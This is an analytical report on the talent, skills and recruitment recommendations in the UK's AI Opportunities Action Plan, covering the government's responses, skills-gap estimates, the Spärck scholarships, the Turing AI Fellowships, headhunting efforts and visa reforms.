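# Matt Clifford's proposals on AI talent, skills and recruitment in the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

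## What Clifford proposed and what the government agreed to

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* consists of 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. The government published it on 13 January 2025 as an independent report, together with an official reply to each recommendation. Most of the plan concerns computing power, data, regulation and the use of AI in public services. Ten recommendations concern how Britain should train AI workers, support outstanding students and researchers, recruit leading scientists from abroad and hire technical experts into the civil service. Nine of these, recommendations 14 to 22, are in a chapter on scientists and founders. The tenth, recommendation 36, is among the proposals for trying out AI in government.

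Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor that picks promising individuals before they have a company and helps them find a co-founder. His talent proposals show some of the same focus on individuals. He also helped organise the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. When the plan came out, he chaired ARIA, the public agency for high-risk research, as Times Higher Education noted in *'Rhodes Scholarships for AI' backed under UK action plan* (2025).

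Peter Kyle, the new head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), commissioned the plan from Clifford in July 2024, just after Labour won a general election. Kyle described this as one of his first acts in office. Clifford later advised the prime minister, Keir Starmer, on AI. He left that post in July 2025, when eight of the ten deadlines for the talent proposals were still to come.

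### Two goals for talent

Clifford wanted Britain, within five years, to train tens of thousands more AI professionals and raise its share of the world's top 1,000 AI researchers. He put both goals into a single sentence, but they have little in common in practice.

According to the Action Plan, 46,000 students graduated from AI-relevant courses in the UK in 2022. This was the highest number in Europe, ahead of Germany's 32,000, though Finland and others produced more per head. Training tens of thousands more professionals will take years. Universities need more teachers and better courses, and colleges and employers have to create routes that do not require a degree.

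Ten people make up one percentage point of the world's top 1,000 researchers. Expanding university places will hardly change the UK's share by 2030, since someone who starts a degree in 2025 will very rarely be in that group five years later. Approaching leading researchers personally and offering them a quick visa and a good laboratory to join might raise it. But ten such arrivals would do almost nothing directly to fill a shortage of tens of thousands of people.

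Clifford argued that recruiting even a few such people matters because the countries that attract them will have an outsized role in AI. He pointed to the United States, which is the top destination for these researchers and where most recent breakthroughs have happened, and said the effort would be worthwhile "if one individual founds the next DeepMind or OpenAI". The American example is weaker than it looks, because the United States also has the capital and the computers, which may be what attracts researchers. Hoping for a single founder may well be a good bet, but such founders are rare, and a government could recruit competently for a decade without finding one.

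Recommendations 14 to 19 serve the training goal over five years, while Clifford wanted action on recommendations 20 to 22, which concern leading researchers, "within the next year". He listed the scholarship scheme in recommendation 18 with the training measures, but it is an elite programme with an initial intake of 100 exceptional students and can add almost nothing to a target in the tens of thousands.

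Neither goal had a usable baseline. Clifford justified the training target as a way to bridge the estimated gap between the supply of AI workers and the demand for them, but he gave no figure for the gap, and his footnote reads, in full, "Based on internal DSIT estimates." He acknowledged that current estimates were "imprecise and outdated". The last government-funded survey of the AI labour market was from 2020, and the official dashboard on jobs and skills still relied on supply data from 2019. Recommendation 14 therefore asks the government to measure the gap that the target is supposed to close. Measuring first is sensible, but in January 2025 nobody outside DSIT could check whether 20,000 or 90,000 extra professionals would be enough. France's national AI commission, which Clifford cited as a parallel, had at least worked out that the country would need three times as many AI graduates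 within a decade.

The researcher goal is less well defined than the training goal. It has no footnote, no current share, no target share and no rule for deciding who belongs to the thousand. A ranking by citations would produce a different list from a ranking by what the big laboratories will pay. Read literally, the goal requires a gain of only one person. The government did not fix this later. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* infographic (2026), published for the plan's first anniversary, reports 200,000 people studying AI-related subjects in higher education and one million AI courses delivered since June 2025, but gives no figure for leading researchers. The course figure is only a loose proxy for the training goal, because a course delivered is not the same as a professional trained.

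### The official answers

The UK government's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) gave each recommendation a verdict, a sentence or two of explanation and a delivery date. The answers to the ten recommendations on talent are below. Skills England, which appears twice, is the government body that assesses skills needs and shapes training in England.

| No. | What Clifford asked for | Verdict | What the government undertook to do | Date |
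|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Measure the AI skills gap | Agree | Skills England to assess skills needs, including AI | Spring 2025 |
| 15 | More AI graduates, with skills that industry wants | Agree | Support universities in developing AI courses | Autumn 2027 |
| 16 | A more diverse talent pool | Agree | "Explore" more activities for girls in schools; publish a plan on gender balance | Autumn 2026 |
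| 17 | Routes into AI besides university | Agree | Skills England to bring employers, trainers and unions together | Autumn 2026 |
| 18 | A flagship scholarship scheme | Agree | "Explore" the right level of study; aim to set up a scheme | Autumn 2026 |
| 19 | Lifelong learning that is ready for AI | Agree | Education department to take forward alongside a curriculum review | Autumn 2025 |
| 20 | A government headhunting team | Agree | "Consider" how to achieve it | Spring 2026 |
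| 21 | Visas for graduates of top AI universities | Partially agree | Set out in the Industrial Strategy how to attract skilled AI workers | Summer 2025 |
| 22 | More Turing AI Fellowships, which fund researchers | Agree | Expand AI fellowships with the funding body UKRI | Autumn 2026 |
| 36 | Support for hiring AI experts into government | Agree | Build on existing hiring work | Ongoing; update in autumn 2025 |

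Clifford's one-year deadline for recommendations 20 to 22 ran out in January 2026. Ministers set later dates for two of them, spring 2026 for headhunting and autumn 2026 for the fellowships. Only the visa proposal had a date within his deadline, and it was the one talent proposal they agreed to only in part. For summer 2025 they promised a passage in a strategy document, and they referred graduates of unlisted universities to existing visa routes.

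The table in the government's response shows that it agreed to 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations. It partly agreed to number 21, on visas, and number 13, on a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI. To number 24, on reforming the copyright rules for text and data mining, it replied only that it had launched a consultation. Accounts of the plan often state incorrectly that the government accepted all 50. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) wrote that it had "committed to implementing 50 recommendations", and the entry on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) in the OECD's database of national AI policies contains much the same claim. The mistake is easy to make because Starmer's foreword to the response endorsed the plan and promised to take the recommendations forward without mentioning exceptions.

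"Agree" is also a generous label for some of the 47. The government mainly promised to "explore" something in response to ten of them (numbers 7 to 12, on data, which all received the same paragraph, and numbers 16, 18, 33 and 41), to "consider" something for number 20, and to "scope" options for numbers 38, 39, 40 and 44. In 15 answers, nearly a third of those marked "agree", it was therefore mainly promising to study the idea. The answers to numbers 16 and 18 also contained something firmer, a published plan in one case and a target date for a new scheme in the other. Ministers could hardly have promised much money, because they were replying on the day of publication, months before the 2025 Spending Review that would set departmental budgets.

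Some of the government's firm answers cover less than Clifford requested, which is harder to notice than a vague verb. Recommendation 36 contained three specific proposals, including a pay benchmark of at least 75% of private-sector rates. The government replied with one sentence about building on the hiring work of two existing government teams, and mentioned none of the three proposals. In recommendation 22, Clifford asked for 40 fellowships, and the government agreed to an expansion without stating its size.

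### The count of 38 out of 50

This narrowing affects how to read the best-known statistic about the plan. In its progress report of 29 January 2026, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, the government announced that it had "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". Those commitments were the government's replies of January 2025, not Clifford's recommendations. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle at DSIT, dropped the distinction in her foreword and wrote that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions". By the measure of its own commitments, DSIT could count recommendation 36 as met once it had built on its earlier hiring work, even if no official's pay had come near the benchmark.

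The scoring was not always lenient, however. On text and data mining, the government responded only that it had launched a consultation, so it had met its own commitment before the plan was published. Yet the online dashboard accompanying the progress report listed the reform as not yet started, according to the law firm CMS in *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). The scorers seem to have judged that item against Clifford's proposal rather than the government's commitment.

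The total is of little use for judging the talent proposals. The One Year On report has no breakdown by recommendation and leaves that to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* dashboard (2026). The prime minister's data science team built the dashboard, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*. Six of the ten proposals were not yet due in January 2026 under the government's timetable. The report describes new scholarships, free courses, wider visa routes and a recruitment team. It contains no estimate of the size of the skills gap, although the assessment was due in spring 2025, and nothing on the gender-balance plan or the Turing AI Fellowships, which were due by the autumn. These omissions from a short progress report do not prove that nothing had happened, but readers cannot use the report to check.

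Lewis Silkin graded 38 out of 50 as "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The industry association techUK, in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), welcomed the progress and named skills programmes among the areas that had advanced most. It added that success would increasingly be measured by the use of AI across the economy rather than the number of actions "launched or completed on paper".

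Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, was harsher. In *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, Li argued that dashboards track money allocated and programmes launched, but not whether any of it changes the country's growth. Li also doubted the premise of the training goal, arguing that British firms hold back from AI because liability is unclear and regulation ambiguous, and that a larger supply of trained people will not change that. Clifford assumed that there was already unmet demand for skilled workers, but neither he nor Li could cite a published estimate of the gap.

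### A new prime minister

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026 and immediately abolished DSIT. On 21 July, his first full day in office, he announced a wider reorganisation of Whitehall, according to Global Government Forum's *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government' on first day* (2026). Kendall left the government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026). He is not a full cabinet minister, and he works across the business department and the Cabinet Office, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'*.

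The loss of DSIT matters more for the talent proposals than the new seat does. The government response had given the department a role in eight of the ten proposals, and the unit that tracked progress on the whole plan was part of the department. According to Ball's *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (2026), DSIT's AI work then moved to three parts of government. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and had been the government's most successful recruiter of AI researchers, moved to a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. The culture department took over the Incubator for AI and the Government Digital Service, the two teams whose hiring work the government had promised to build on under recommendation 36. The business department took over AI adoption and frontier technology.

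Ministers defended the change as a way to spread technology policy across government. Ball thought they risked spreading it too thinly for anyone to grasp, and questioned how much of it Narayan would oversee day to day. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Four of the ten talent proposals were due that autumn.

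## Training AI workers and funding students and researchers

DSIT began work on Clifford's first training proposal, measuring the skills gap, before the plan came out. In December 2024 it hired a consultancy to repeat the government's 2020 survey of the AI labour market.

### The size of the skills gap

The *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (Gardiner & Theobald, 2025) used a questionnaire sent to 3,940 organisations, of which only 119 (3%) replied. Nearly all were small or medium-sized firms, and half were in London. They chose whether to take part, and an employer that is struggling to hire has more reason to answer questions about skills shortages than one that isn't.

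Of those that replied, 97% reported at least one skills gap, and 57% reported a gap in technical skills, up from 49% in 2020. The consultants called this a "critical skills gap". Yet hiring seemed to have become easier. Among the 66 firms that answered the question on recruitment, 35% had at least one vacancy that was hard to fill, down from 69% five years earlier. The share of firms that had missed business goals because their staff lacked technical skills also fell, from 35% to 28%. The samples are too small for any of these changes to mean very much, but they are poor evidence of a worsening shortage. The figures also cannot be used to estimate how many workers are missing, because a firm short of one engineer counts the same as a firm short of 200.

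In *AI Skills for Life and Work*, University of Warwick economists Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio (2026) estimated that 158,000 British jobs directly involved AI in 2024 and projected 3.9 million by 2035. They took existing employment forecasts and used job adverts to identify occupations linked to AI. They then used the growth in AI patents to estimate how many people in those occupations would work with the technology, assuming that AI use at work follows roughly the same pattern as AI patents, with a delay. They described the work as exploratory. The largest group in their projection is "implementers", who apply AI tools in their own field, so most of the 3.9 million are not the professionals Clifford wanted to train.

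Skills England used much broader categories. Its 2025 assessment forecast that priority occupations, which include jobs in social care and construction, would grow from 5.9 million to 6.7 million jobs by 2030, FE News reported. A year later, Skills England's *Landmark report sets out action to address key skills gaps* estimated that all the priority sectors together would need up to 1.8 million additional workers over a decade.

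The UK Government's *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* for digital and technologies, published on 1 June 2026, comes closest to an answer. In it, Skills England and DSIT projected 239,000 more jobs by 2035 in 30 occupations, including programmers, electrical engineers and IT support technicians. This figure assumes that employment will grow as fast as it did in the digital sector between 2011 and 2024. An alternative method gave 94,100 more jobs. A further 249,000 workers would be needed to replace people who leave.

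None of these figures measures the gap between demand and supply. The government has paid for several forecasts of demand since January 2025, and they differ so widely that a minister could use them to justify almost any training target.

### University courses

If "tens of thousands" of extra professionals meant 50,000 over five years, for example, Britain would need 10,000 more a year. If every extra graduate became an AI professional in Britain, universities would need to produce about 22% more graduates from AI-relevant courses than the 46,000 in 2022. But many graduates will not. According to the UK Government assessment, 58% of computing graduates who found work went into one of the 30 priority occupations. At that rate, universities would need to produce about 17,000 extra graduates a year, an increase of 37%.

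The number of computing degrees rose by 40% in the two years to 2023–24, to about 50,000, before Clifford wrote his plan. If the plan's goal is simply more graduates, the existing trend might have come close to meeting it.

Clifford also wanted universities to design better courses with industry, and he named three foreign models without explaining them. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, students on co-operative degrees alternate terms of study with terms of paid work, so they graduate with considerable experience. The Technical University of Munich and the city's other large university jointly run CDTM, a centre where selected students from different subjects work on technology projects with companies alongside their main degree. Under France's CIFRE scheme, a company employs a doctoral student, a university laboratory supervises the research, and the state pays the company a subsidy.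 CDTM is a small elite programme and CIFRE trains researchers, so neither offers much guidance on producing thousands of graduates. Waterloo offers more, but its model depends on many employers being willing to take students every term.

In interviews with Gardiner & Theobald, many British employers complained that AI degrees were too theoretical and that universities could not revise their courses fast enough. The survey results were more favourable to universities. Among firms with hard-to-fill vacancies, the share that blamed a lack of technical skills fell from 65% in 2020 to 30% in 2025, which the consultants credited to better education. Only 5% of firms named partnership with a university as their main way of recruiting. Employers who want more practical courses may therefore have to contribute more to them, which is hard for very small companies.

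The government's main response on course quality is a £7.8 million fund, the AI Professional Degree and Traineeship Accelerator, which helps universities develop practical AI teaching and graduate traineeships. In the illustration above, that would come to £780 for each of one year's 10,000 extra graduates, which may pay for course design but will not pay for many lecturers. Clifford asked the government to help universities increase their teaching capacity when many were cutting staff to balance their budgets. The government promised "support" but attached no money to it.

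### Women and apprentices

Clifford argued for widening the pool partly because it would add workers. A 2021 Alan Turing Institute report found that women made up only 22% of people working in AI and data science, and he wrote that parity would mean "thousands of additional workers", which was probably an understatement. If women hold 22% of the 158,000 AI jobs that Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio counted, Britain would need almost 90,000 more women in AI jobs to reach parity without losing any men. This figure is rough because the two sources define AI work differently, but it is larger than the whole training target on most readings.

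Gardiner & Theobald put the share of women at 20% in 2025, down from 24% in 2020. Over the same period, the proportion of firms with no women in AI roles fell from 53% to 41%. A survey of about 100 mostly tiny firms cannot show whether women's position improved or worsened, but it gives no sign of rapid progress.

Government-funded conversion courses, which prepare graduates of other subjects for AI work, had already made the intake more diverse, but Clifford noted that they help only at the top end. He wanted action in schools, including hackathons and competitions. His evidence was a study of cybersecurity contests in American high schools, which is only indirect evidence about AI careers in Britain. The government promised to explore more activities for girls, but this did not address poverty. The Fair Education Alliance's *Response to Government AI Action Plan* raised poverty straight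 away, noting that one in four young people has no laptop or similar device, which would make it hard for them to take part in a hackathon.

Apprenticeships are the main alternative to a degree. The consultants' report found that 19% of firms had taken on an apprentice in an AI role, while apprentices made up only 3% of these firms' AI staff. Its executive summary wrongly states that apprentices rose from 3% of AI hires in 2020 to 19% in 2025. Employers complained that apprentices must complete a formal qualification, which can be out of date by the time they finish.

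The official figures are more encouraging. About 13,000 people completed digital technology apprenticeships in 2023–24, and numbers had grown 46% to 82% in two years, depending on the level. Those who found work were about as likely as computing graduates to enter a priority occupation. However, more than half of the apprentices had qualified at A-level standard or below, and Skills England expects 89% of the additional digital jobs to require a higher qualification. Clifford thought university would remain the most common way into AI until at least 2030.

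### Demand for junior programmers

All these routes produce beginners, and AI agents now do much of the coding that beginners used to learn on. In the June 2026 assessment, Skills England described AI code generation as mainstream and reported that agents also increasingly review, merge and deploy code. Work is shifting from routine coding and testing to checking AI output and taking responsibility for it.

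The projections do not reflect this. Programmers and software developers still head the list, with 69,000 additional jobs by 2035. Skills England did not adjust the figures because it considered the evidence of an effect on employment weak, but it warned of a "heightened risk" that forecasts for digital occupations are too high. The figures are an odd basis for planning, because extending the growth of 2011–2024 to 2035 means assuming that the arrival of coding agents changes nothing, which seems among the least likely possibilities.

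Fewer junior jobs would not necessarily mean less demand for skilled people. Even in early 2025, employers surveyed by Gardiner & Theobald found specialists and leaders much harder to recruit than staff for whom AI was a sideline. Their most common complaints were a lack of suitable candidates and competition from other employers, followed by candidates' lack of work experience. Universities cannot supply that experience on their own. If firms stop hiring juniors because agents are cheaper, they will also stop producing the senior engineers they say they lack, and paid placements like Waterloo's will matter more than the number of degrees. Nobody has good British figures yet on how far junior hiring has fallen for this reason. Skills England planned to study the risk over the following year.

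### Ten million workers

Clifford's proposal for lifelong learning was vague. He asked the government to make sure that workers could retrain, and pointed to Singapore's national online platform for AI courses and South Korea's AI curriculum in schools. The government built a platform similar to Singapore's, called AI Skills Boost, which offers free courses from industry partners. Its goal is to give 10 million workers, about a third of the British workforce, key AI skills by 2030, up from an earlier goal of 7.5 million.

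In his foreword to the One Year On report, Starmer described the first million courses as progress towards 10 million workers, but the number of courses taken is not the number of workers trained. One person who takes four courses adds four to the course total, and someone who opens a course and learns nothing may also add to it, though they should not count as a trained worker. The UK government's account of the programme includes no completion rate and no test of what people could do afterwards.

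Teaching 10 million workers to use AI, however well, would not help meet the target for AI professionals. A course in using a chatbot at work can make accountants more productive, and it may be excellent value, but it does not teach them to train a model or check an agent's code. Ministers should count these courses towards recommendation 19, on retraining, rather than recommendation 15.

They also provide fairly little retraining. The National Foundation for Educational Research's *Up to three million UK jobs at risk over the next decade* (2025) forecast that between one and three million jobs in declining occupations could disappear by 2035, mostly in administration, secretarial work, customer service and machine operation. A secretary who loses their job needs a new occupation, which usually takes months of training and some income in the meantime. The CBI, the employers' organisation,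 welcomed the skills initiative but warned that closing the gap would take "more than policy intent". Part of the government's answer is a new unit on AI and the future of work, which will advise on when new policies are needed. The unit is reasonable, but it postpones the expensive decisions.

TechFirst, the other large programme, has £187 million for technology skills in general. The One Year On report lists the course-design fund and two selective scholarship schemes under it, so a good part of the money will go to hundreds of people rather than millions.

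### Scholarships

Clifford proposed a single scholarship scheme for undergraduates and master's students from Britain and abroad, starting with 100 scholars and intended to rank with the Rhodes, Marshall and Fulbright scholarships. Companies would help fund it, and scholars would get placements in AI firms or in government. He suggested a strong performance in a competition such as the International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence of exceptional promise.

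In June 2025 the UK Government announced the Spärck AI scholarships, named after the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones, in *Top talent backed with master's funding*. They pay for master's degrees at Oxford, Cambridge, Imperial, UCL, Southampton, Edinburgh, Newcastle, Manchester and Bristol, and are open to foreign students. The government put in £17.2 million and the universities agreed to share the cost. Firms such as Darktrace, Faculty and PolyAI signed up, and the scheme was to offer work placements and mentoring, including at the AI Security Institute.

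TechGrad is open only to British undergraduates. It combines a scholarship with work placements in AI and related industries. The first cohort, in 2026, has up to 350 places, and up to 900 students a year are planned after that. Together the two schemes offer several times as many places as Clifford requested.

TechGrad and the Spärck scholarships still miss one group that Clifford seems to have had in mind, olympiad contestants, who are still at school. A brilliant 18-year-old from Romania or Vietnam is ineligible for TechGrad because of their nationality and is three or four years too young for a Spärck scholarship. By the time they are old enough, they may well have a degree from MIT and a job offer in California. Funding master's degrees gets scholars into the workforce sooner and costs less per person, but it means the UK competes for people after other countries have had the chance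 to recruit them.

The first Spärck scholars were due to start in October 2026. The June 2025 announcement promised "at least 100", but by the time applications opened the number was up to 100 across all nine universities, according to FindAMasters' *Spärck AI Scholarship*. The listing gives the value at UCL as full fees plus £22,780 for a year's living costs. The University of Edinburgh advertised at least six awards with a stipend of £20,780, whatever a student's fee status. Imperial College London's *Spärck AI Scholarships* offered fees only at the home rate, which would leave a foreign scholar with a large bill. These figures are for places on offer and do not show how many people enrolled. The £17.2 million is far more than 100 one-year master's degrees cost, so it presumably covers several cohorts, which would fit the "hundreds" of scholars in the One Year On report.

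The University of Edinburgh's *Spärck AI Scholarship programme* used a conventional selection process. Applicants submitted a personal statement, an essay, a reference and a statement on equality and diversity. Shortlisted candidates had interviews in May 2026, and the results were due in July. This is a sensible way to choose good master's students, but it is less clear that it would find the unusual talents Clifford described, who may have solved very hard problems but have little experience of writing personal statements.

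The Spärck scholarships match the Rhodes scholarships in number, at about 100 a year, but Rhodes scholars normally get at least two years at Oxford and join a network more than a century old. The Spärck scholarships will have to build a similar reputation, and it will take much longer than one parliament to find out whether they have.

### Turing AI Fellowships

Of the 40 fellowships Clifford wanted, 15 would be new Pioneer fellowships to let specialists in other fields acquire deep technical skills in AI. The other 25 would go to people who were already AI researchers, through the existing Acceleration and World-Leading schemes. They were meant to keep the number of fellows steady for three years as earlier awards ran out. The World-Leading scheme had always been small, starting with five fellows in 2021 and adding two in October 2023 and three in October 2024, according to the UK Government's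 *Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships*.

On 16 November 2026, UKRI announced 20 new fellows, who will share more than £39 million. Seventeen are Pioneers, two more than Clifford proposed. The other three hold a new award, the Turing AI Global Fellowship, which is meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. The announcement included no Acceleration or World-Leading fellows. If the Global awards count towards Clifford's 25, this round provided three of them.

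Ministers thus expanded the part of the programme that spreads AI into other subjects and did much less for AI research itself. The new fellows include Neil Cummins of the London School of Economics, who will use AI to read more than a million handwritten wills, and Jocelyn Monroe of Oxford, who will use the search for dark matter to develop AI that can reliably spot very rare events. These look like good projects, but training researchers in other fields to use AI does not replace the machine-learning researchers whose fellowships have ended.

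The terms explain some of the difference in numbers. UKRI's *Turing AI pioneer interdisciplinary fellowships* were open to established researchers without a background in core AI, for projects lasting up to three years and costing up to £2,187,500. UKRI pays 80%, so a university hosting a fellow at the maximum must find about £437,000. Even if all 17 Pioneers received the most UKRI would pay, more than £9 million would remain for the three Global fellows, an average of more than £3 million each. The UK Government's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* guidance requires Global fellows to work through a British host organisation and spend at least half their working time on the fellowship.

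The Encode fellowship places people who already know AI in British science laboratories, whereas the Pioneer awards teach AI to established scientists. The investment firm Pillar VC runs the fellowship with backing from ARIA, the research agency Clifford chaired. It is not a Turing award and does not count towards the 40, but it may be a quicker way to get AI into a laboratory.

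## Recruiting leading researchers from abroad

In recommendation 20, Clifford proposed a government headhunting team, as good as those of the top AI firms, to recruit a small number of elite AI researchers from abroad. Officials would find these researchers and persuade them to come to the UK, whereas fellowships and scholarships go to people who apply.

### The case for headhunting

Clifford hopes that a recruit from abroad might found the next DeepMind in Britain, and DeepMind's history partly supports this. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, came to University College London as a postdoctoral researcher and met Demis Hassabis there. In 2010 they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman.

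But a headhunter would probably not have called Legg in 2009. He was a junior academic working on general AI, which much of the field then considered eccentric. If Britain wants founders, it should let in a large number of promising young researchers and wait, because nobody can predict which of them will matter. A headhunting team goes after people whose ability is already obvious. Those people can improve British research straight away, which is a good reason to recruit them, but Clifford stressed a different reason.

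Clifford outlined the recruitment process in the UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Officials would choose which researchers to recruit, make each one a specific offer and support them through the move. Recruits would join the AI Security Institute (AISI), another public laboratory, a British company or Sovereign AI, the new government unit that backs AI firms.

Leading researchers are fairly easy to identify, since many publish papers and their peers know who they are. Making them an attractive offer is harder, because civil service pay rules limit what AISI can offer. A company that wants a researcher can usually hire them without an official's help. Officials can probably help most with the move itself, which a slow visa or a partner's job can delay even when everyone involved wants it to happen.

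Clifford said real headhunting would need "appropriate funding", but gave no figure. Elite researchers have since become extremely expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million (about £74 million). The government's entire Global Talent Fund, which has to pay for 60 to 80 people, is worth £54 million.

Ministers cannot win by competing on pay and would be foolish to try. They can compete for researchers who want something besides money, such as a chance to test powerful models on behalf of a government. Some may want to leave the United States. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) pointed to President Trump's fights with leading American universities as an opportunity for Britain.

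### What the government built

The closest thing to Clifford's proposal is the "AI sourcing function" that the UK government described in its One Year On report. Its recruiters include people who used to work at X and Google DeepMind. The government credited them with growing AISI to more than 100 technical staff, including former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Palantir.

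Few public bodies could recruit from such a list of firms, but the list does not show how many people moved to Britain, and the government gave no figure for recruits from abroad. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and several of the other firms have offices there, so some of these recruits may only have changed employers. Hiring them strengthens the government but does not increase the number of AI researchers in Britain. Some of the 100 must also have joined before the plan came out, because Clifford cited AISI's success in attracting talent as the model to build on.

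The Global Talent Taskforce, launched in June 2025, is a joint team of the Office for Investment and the prime minister's office. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025), Chris Bryant, then a trade minister, said it was building a pipeline of talented people considering settling and investing in the UK, and giving them "tailored account management". In January 2026 the government announced that it was doubling the taskforce's resources and bringing in private-sector headhunters, starting with AI. The enlarged team would also help companies open British offices quickly.

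The One Year On report did not say how many people in the pipeline had actually moved. The taskforce's work is most clearly visible in the October 2026 Budget, for which it helped identify obstacles to moving. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*, the government promised to fix a tax problem for residents who invest through American limited liability companies, and to make moving easier for people with existing trusts. These changes will matter far more to wealthy founders and investors than to researchers on university salaries.

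Only the Global Talent Fund has published names. Twelve universities and research institutions share its £54 million over five years, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. The target of 60 to 80 recruits includes the members of each leading researcher's team, so there will be fewer leading researchers. The funding works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per recruit.

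By June 2026 the fund had recruited ten more researchers, after an earlier eight, and all 12 institutions had recruited at least one, according to the UK government's *More leading researchers brought to the UK while Horizon Europe performance strengthens*. Many do not work on AI. Ivana Bukvin, who is moving from Stanford to Cambridge, studies proteins involved in ageing, and Baljit Khakh, who features in *Talent success stories*, is a neuroscientist joining Cardiff. Bryony DuPont, who is leaving Oregon State University for Strathclyde, will use AI to improve energy systems. Two computer scientists are going to Cambridge, according to Times Higher Education's *UK to reimburse visa fees for AI and quantum researchers* (2026). About three recruits therefore have a likely connection to AI, though there may be more, because the government does not count AI researchers separately.

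A proper count of researchers recruited from abroad would subtract those who leave Britain. In November 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked what the government was doing to stop AI researchers from leaving. Baroness Lloyd's reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), began with the Turing AI Pioneer Fellowships and the Spärck scholarships. The Spärck scholarships are for master's students, so they will not keep senior researchers who have offers from abroad.

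### Visas for graduates of top AI universities

Recommendation 21 is better suited than headhunting to finding future founders, because it concerns people at the start of their careers. The High Potential Individual visa lets recent graduates of listed foreign universities come to the UK without a job offer. They can stay for two years, or three if they have a doctorate. Clifford complained that the list left out the Indian Institutes of Technology and, since 2020, Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the world's strongest computer science departments.

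The omissions follow from how the Home Office compiled the list. A university had to be in the top 50 of at least two of three international rankings, which assess whole universities. A specialist institution can train excellent AI researchers and still rank low because it has no medical school and publishes little outside engineering.

The UK government at first pointed graduates of these universities to the Skilled Worker, Innovator Founder, Government Authorised Exchange and Global Talent visas instead of promising to add the universities. None of these visas is a good substitute. The Skilled Worker visa requires a sponsoring employer, and the Innovator Founder visa requires an approved business idea. The exchange visa is temporary and also requires a sponsor. The Global Talent visa is for people who are leaders in their field or can show that they are likely to become one. A gifted 23-year-old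 from Madras who wants to spend a year in London looking for a co-founder might not qualify for any of them.

Ministers later moved towards Clifford's position. In November 2025 they extended the list to the top 100 universities and capped the route at 8,000 applications a year. In the October 2026 Budget they promised to extend the list to the top 150 and raise the cap in proportion, which would take it to about 12,000.

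The Budget passage named no universities. If the two-ranking rule still applies, Carnegie Mellon should have qualified at the first expansion, because it was well inside the top 100 in both the QS and Times Higher Education rankings. The Indian institutes are less likely to benefit. Delhi and Bombay were between 120th and 130th in the QS ranking published in 2025, within a limit of 150, but the leading institutes began boycotting the Times Higher Education ranking in 2020 and do much worse in the third ranking, Shanghai's. The first group of graduates Clifford named may therefore still be ineligible, even after two expansions. A list based on computer science departments would solve this problem and let in fewer people with no connection to AI.

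### What it costs to come

Clifford also asked the government to address the cost and complexity of visas, which he said deterred researchers and hindered start-ups. At 2025 rates, a five-year Global Talent visa cost £766 in fees plus £1,035 a year for the health service, all payable in advance. The total was £5,941 for a single researcher and about £21,000 for a couple with two children. Times Higher Education reported that this visa was the most expensive of its kind among leading science nations. The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee has also criticised the costs.

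In January 2026 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced refunds for researchers in AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. Eligible scale-ups (young, fast-growing companies) can claim back up to £25,000 a year, which would pay for four single researchers or one family of four if it covers the health charge. That is useful to a company with 20 employees. But other scientists still pay in full, and a researcher who has to reclaim £21,000 later still needs the money up front.

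Progress in reducing complexity has been slower. In April 2026, 15 months after the plan, a small group of officials spent a week examining how the government presents Britain to foreign talent online. *Britain Gets Talent* (Sanders, Katz and Silvary, 2026) described the offer as fragmented. The government has meanwhile made the Global Talent visa easier to get through an employer, and more than 100 research-intensive companies can now support applicants.

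### Results of the talent visas

Britain issued 6,655 Global Talent visas in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). Family members received 41% of them, which leaves about 3,900 for researchers, artists and technologists in all fields. The total was 10% below its 2023 peak, despite a year of attention from ministers.

Applications for skilled technology visas, which cover far more ordinary jobs, have fallen by more than a third from a peak of 53,729 in 2022, according to City AM's *Skilled tech visa applications fall again despite AI talent push*. Weak hiring may explain much of the decline. From spring 2027 the government will lower the minimum salaries for sponsored workers in each occupation, which should help smaller firms outside London.

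The Migration Advisory Committee's *Talent routes review*, published on 17 November 2026, provides the best evidence on whether the talent visas work. The committee, which advises the government on immigration policy, concluded that the Global Talent route was largely meeting its objectives. It estimated that people who arrived on the route in 2022–23 would each pay about £420,000 more in tax over their lives than they cost the state, or £2.2 billion in total.

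Earnings vary widely around this average, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Migration Advisory Committee recommends abolishing Innovator Founder visa over poor business performance*. Between 8% and 21% of the main applicants earned less than £12,571 in their second year. The range is wide because some people with no recorded earnings may have left Britain or never come. Low pay is partly due to the inclusion of artists, but the committee found it in other fields too. It expected the lowest-earning fifth to cost the state money over their lifetimes.

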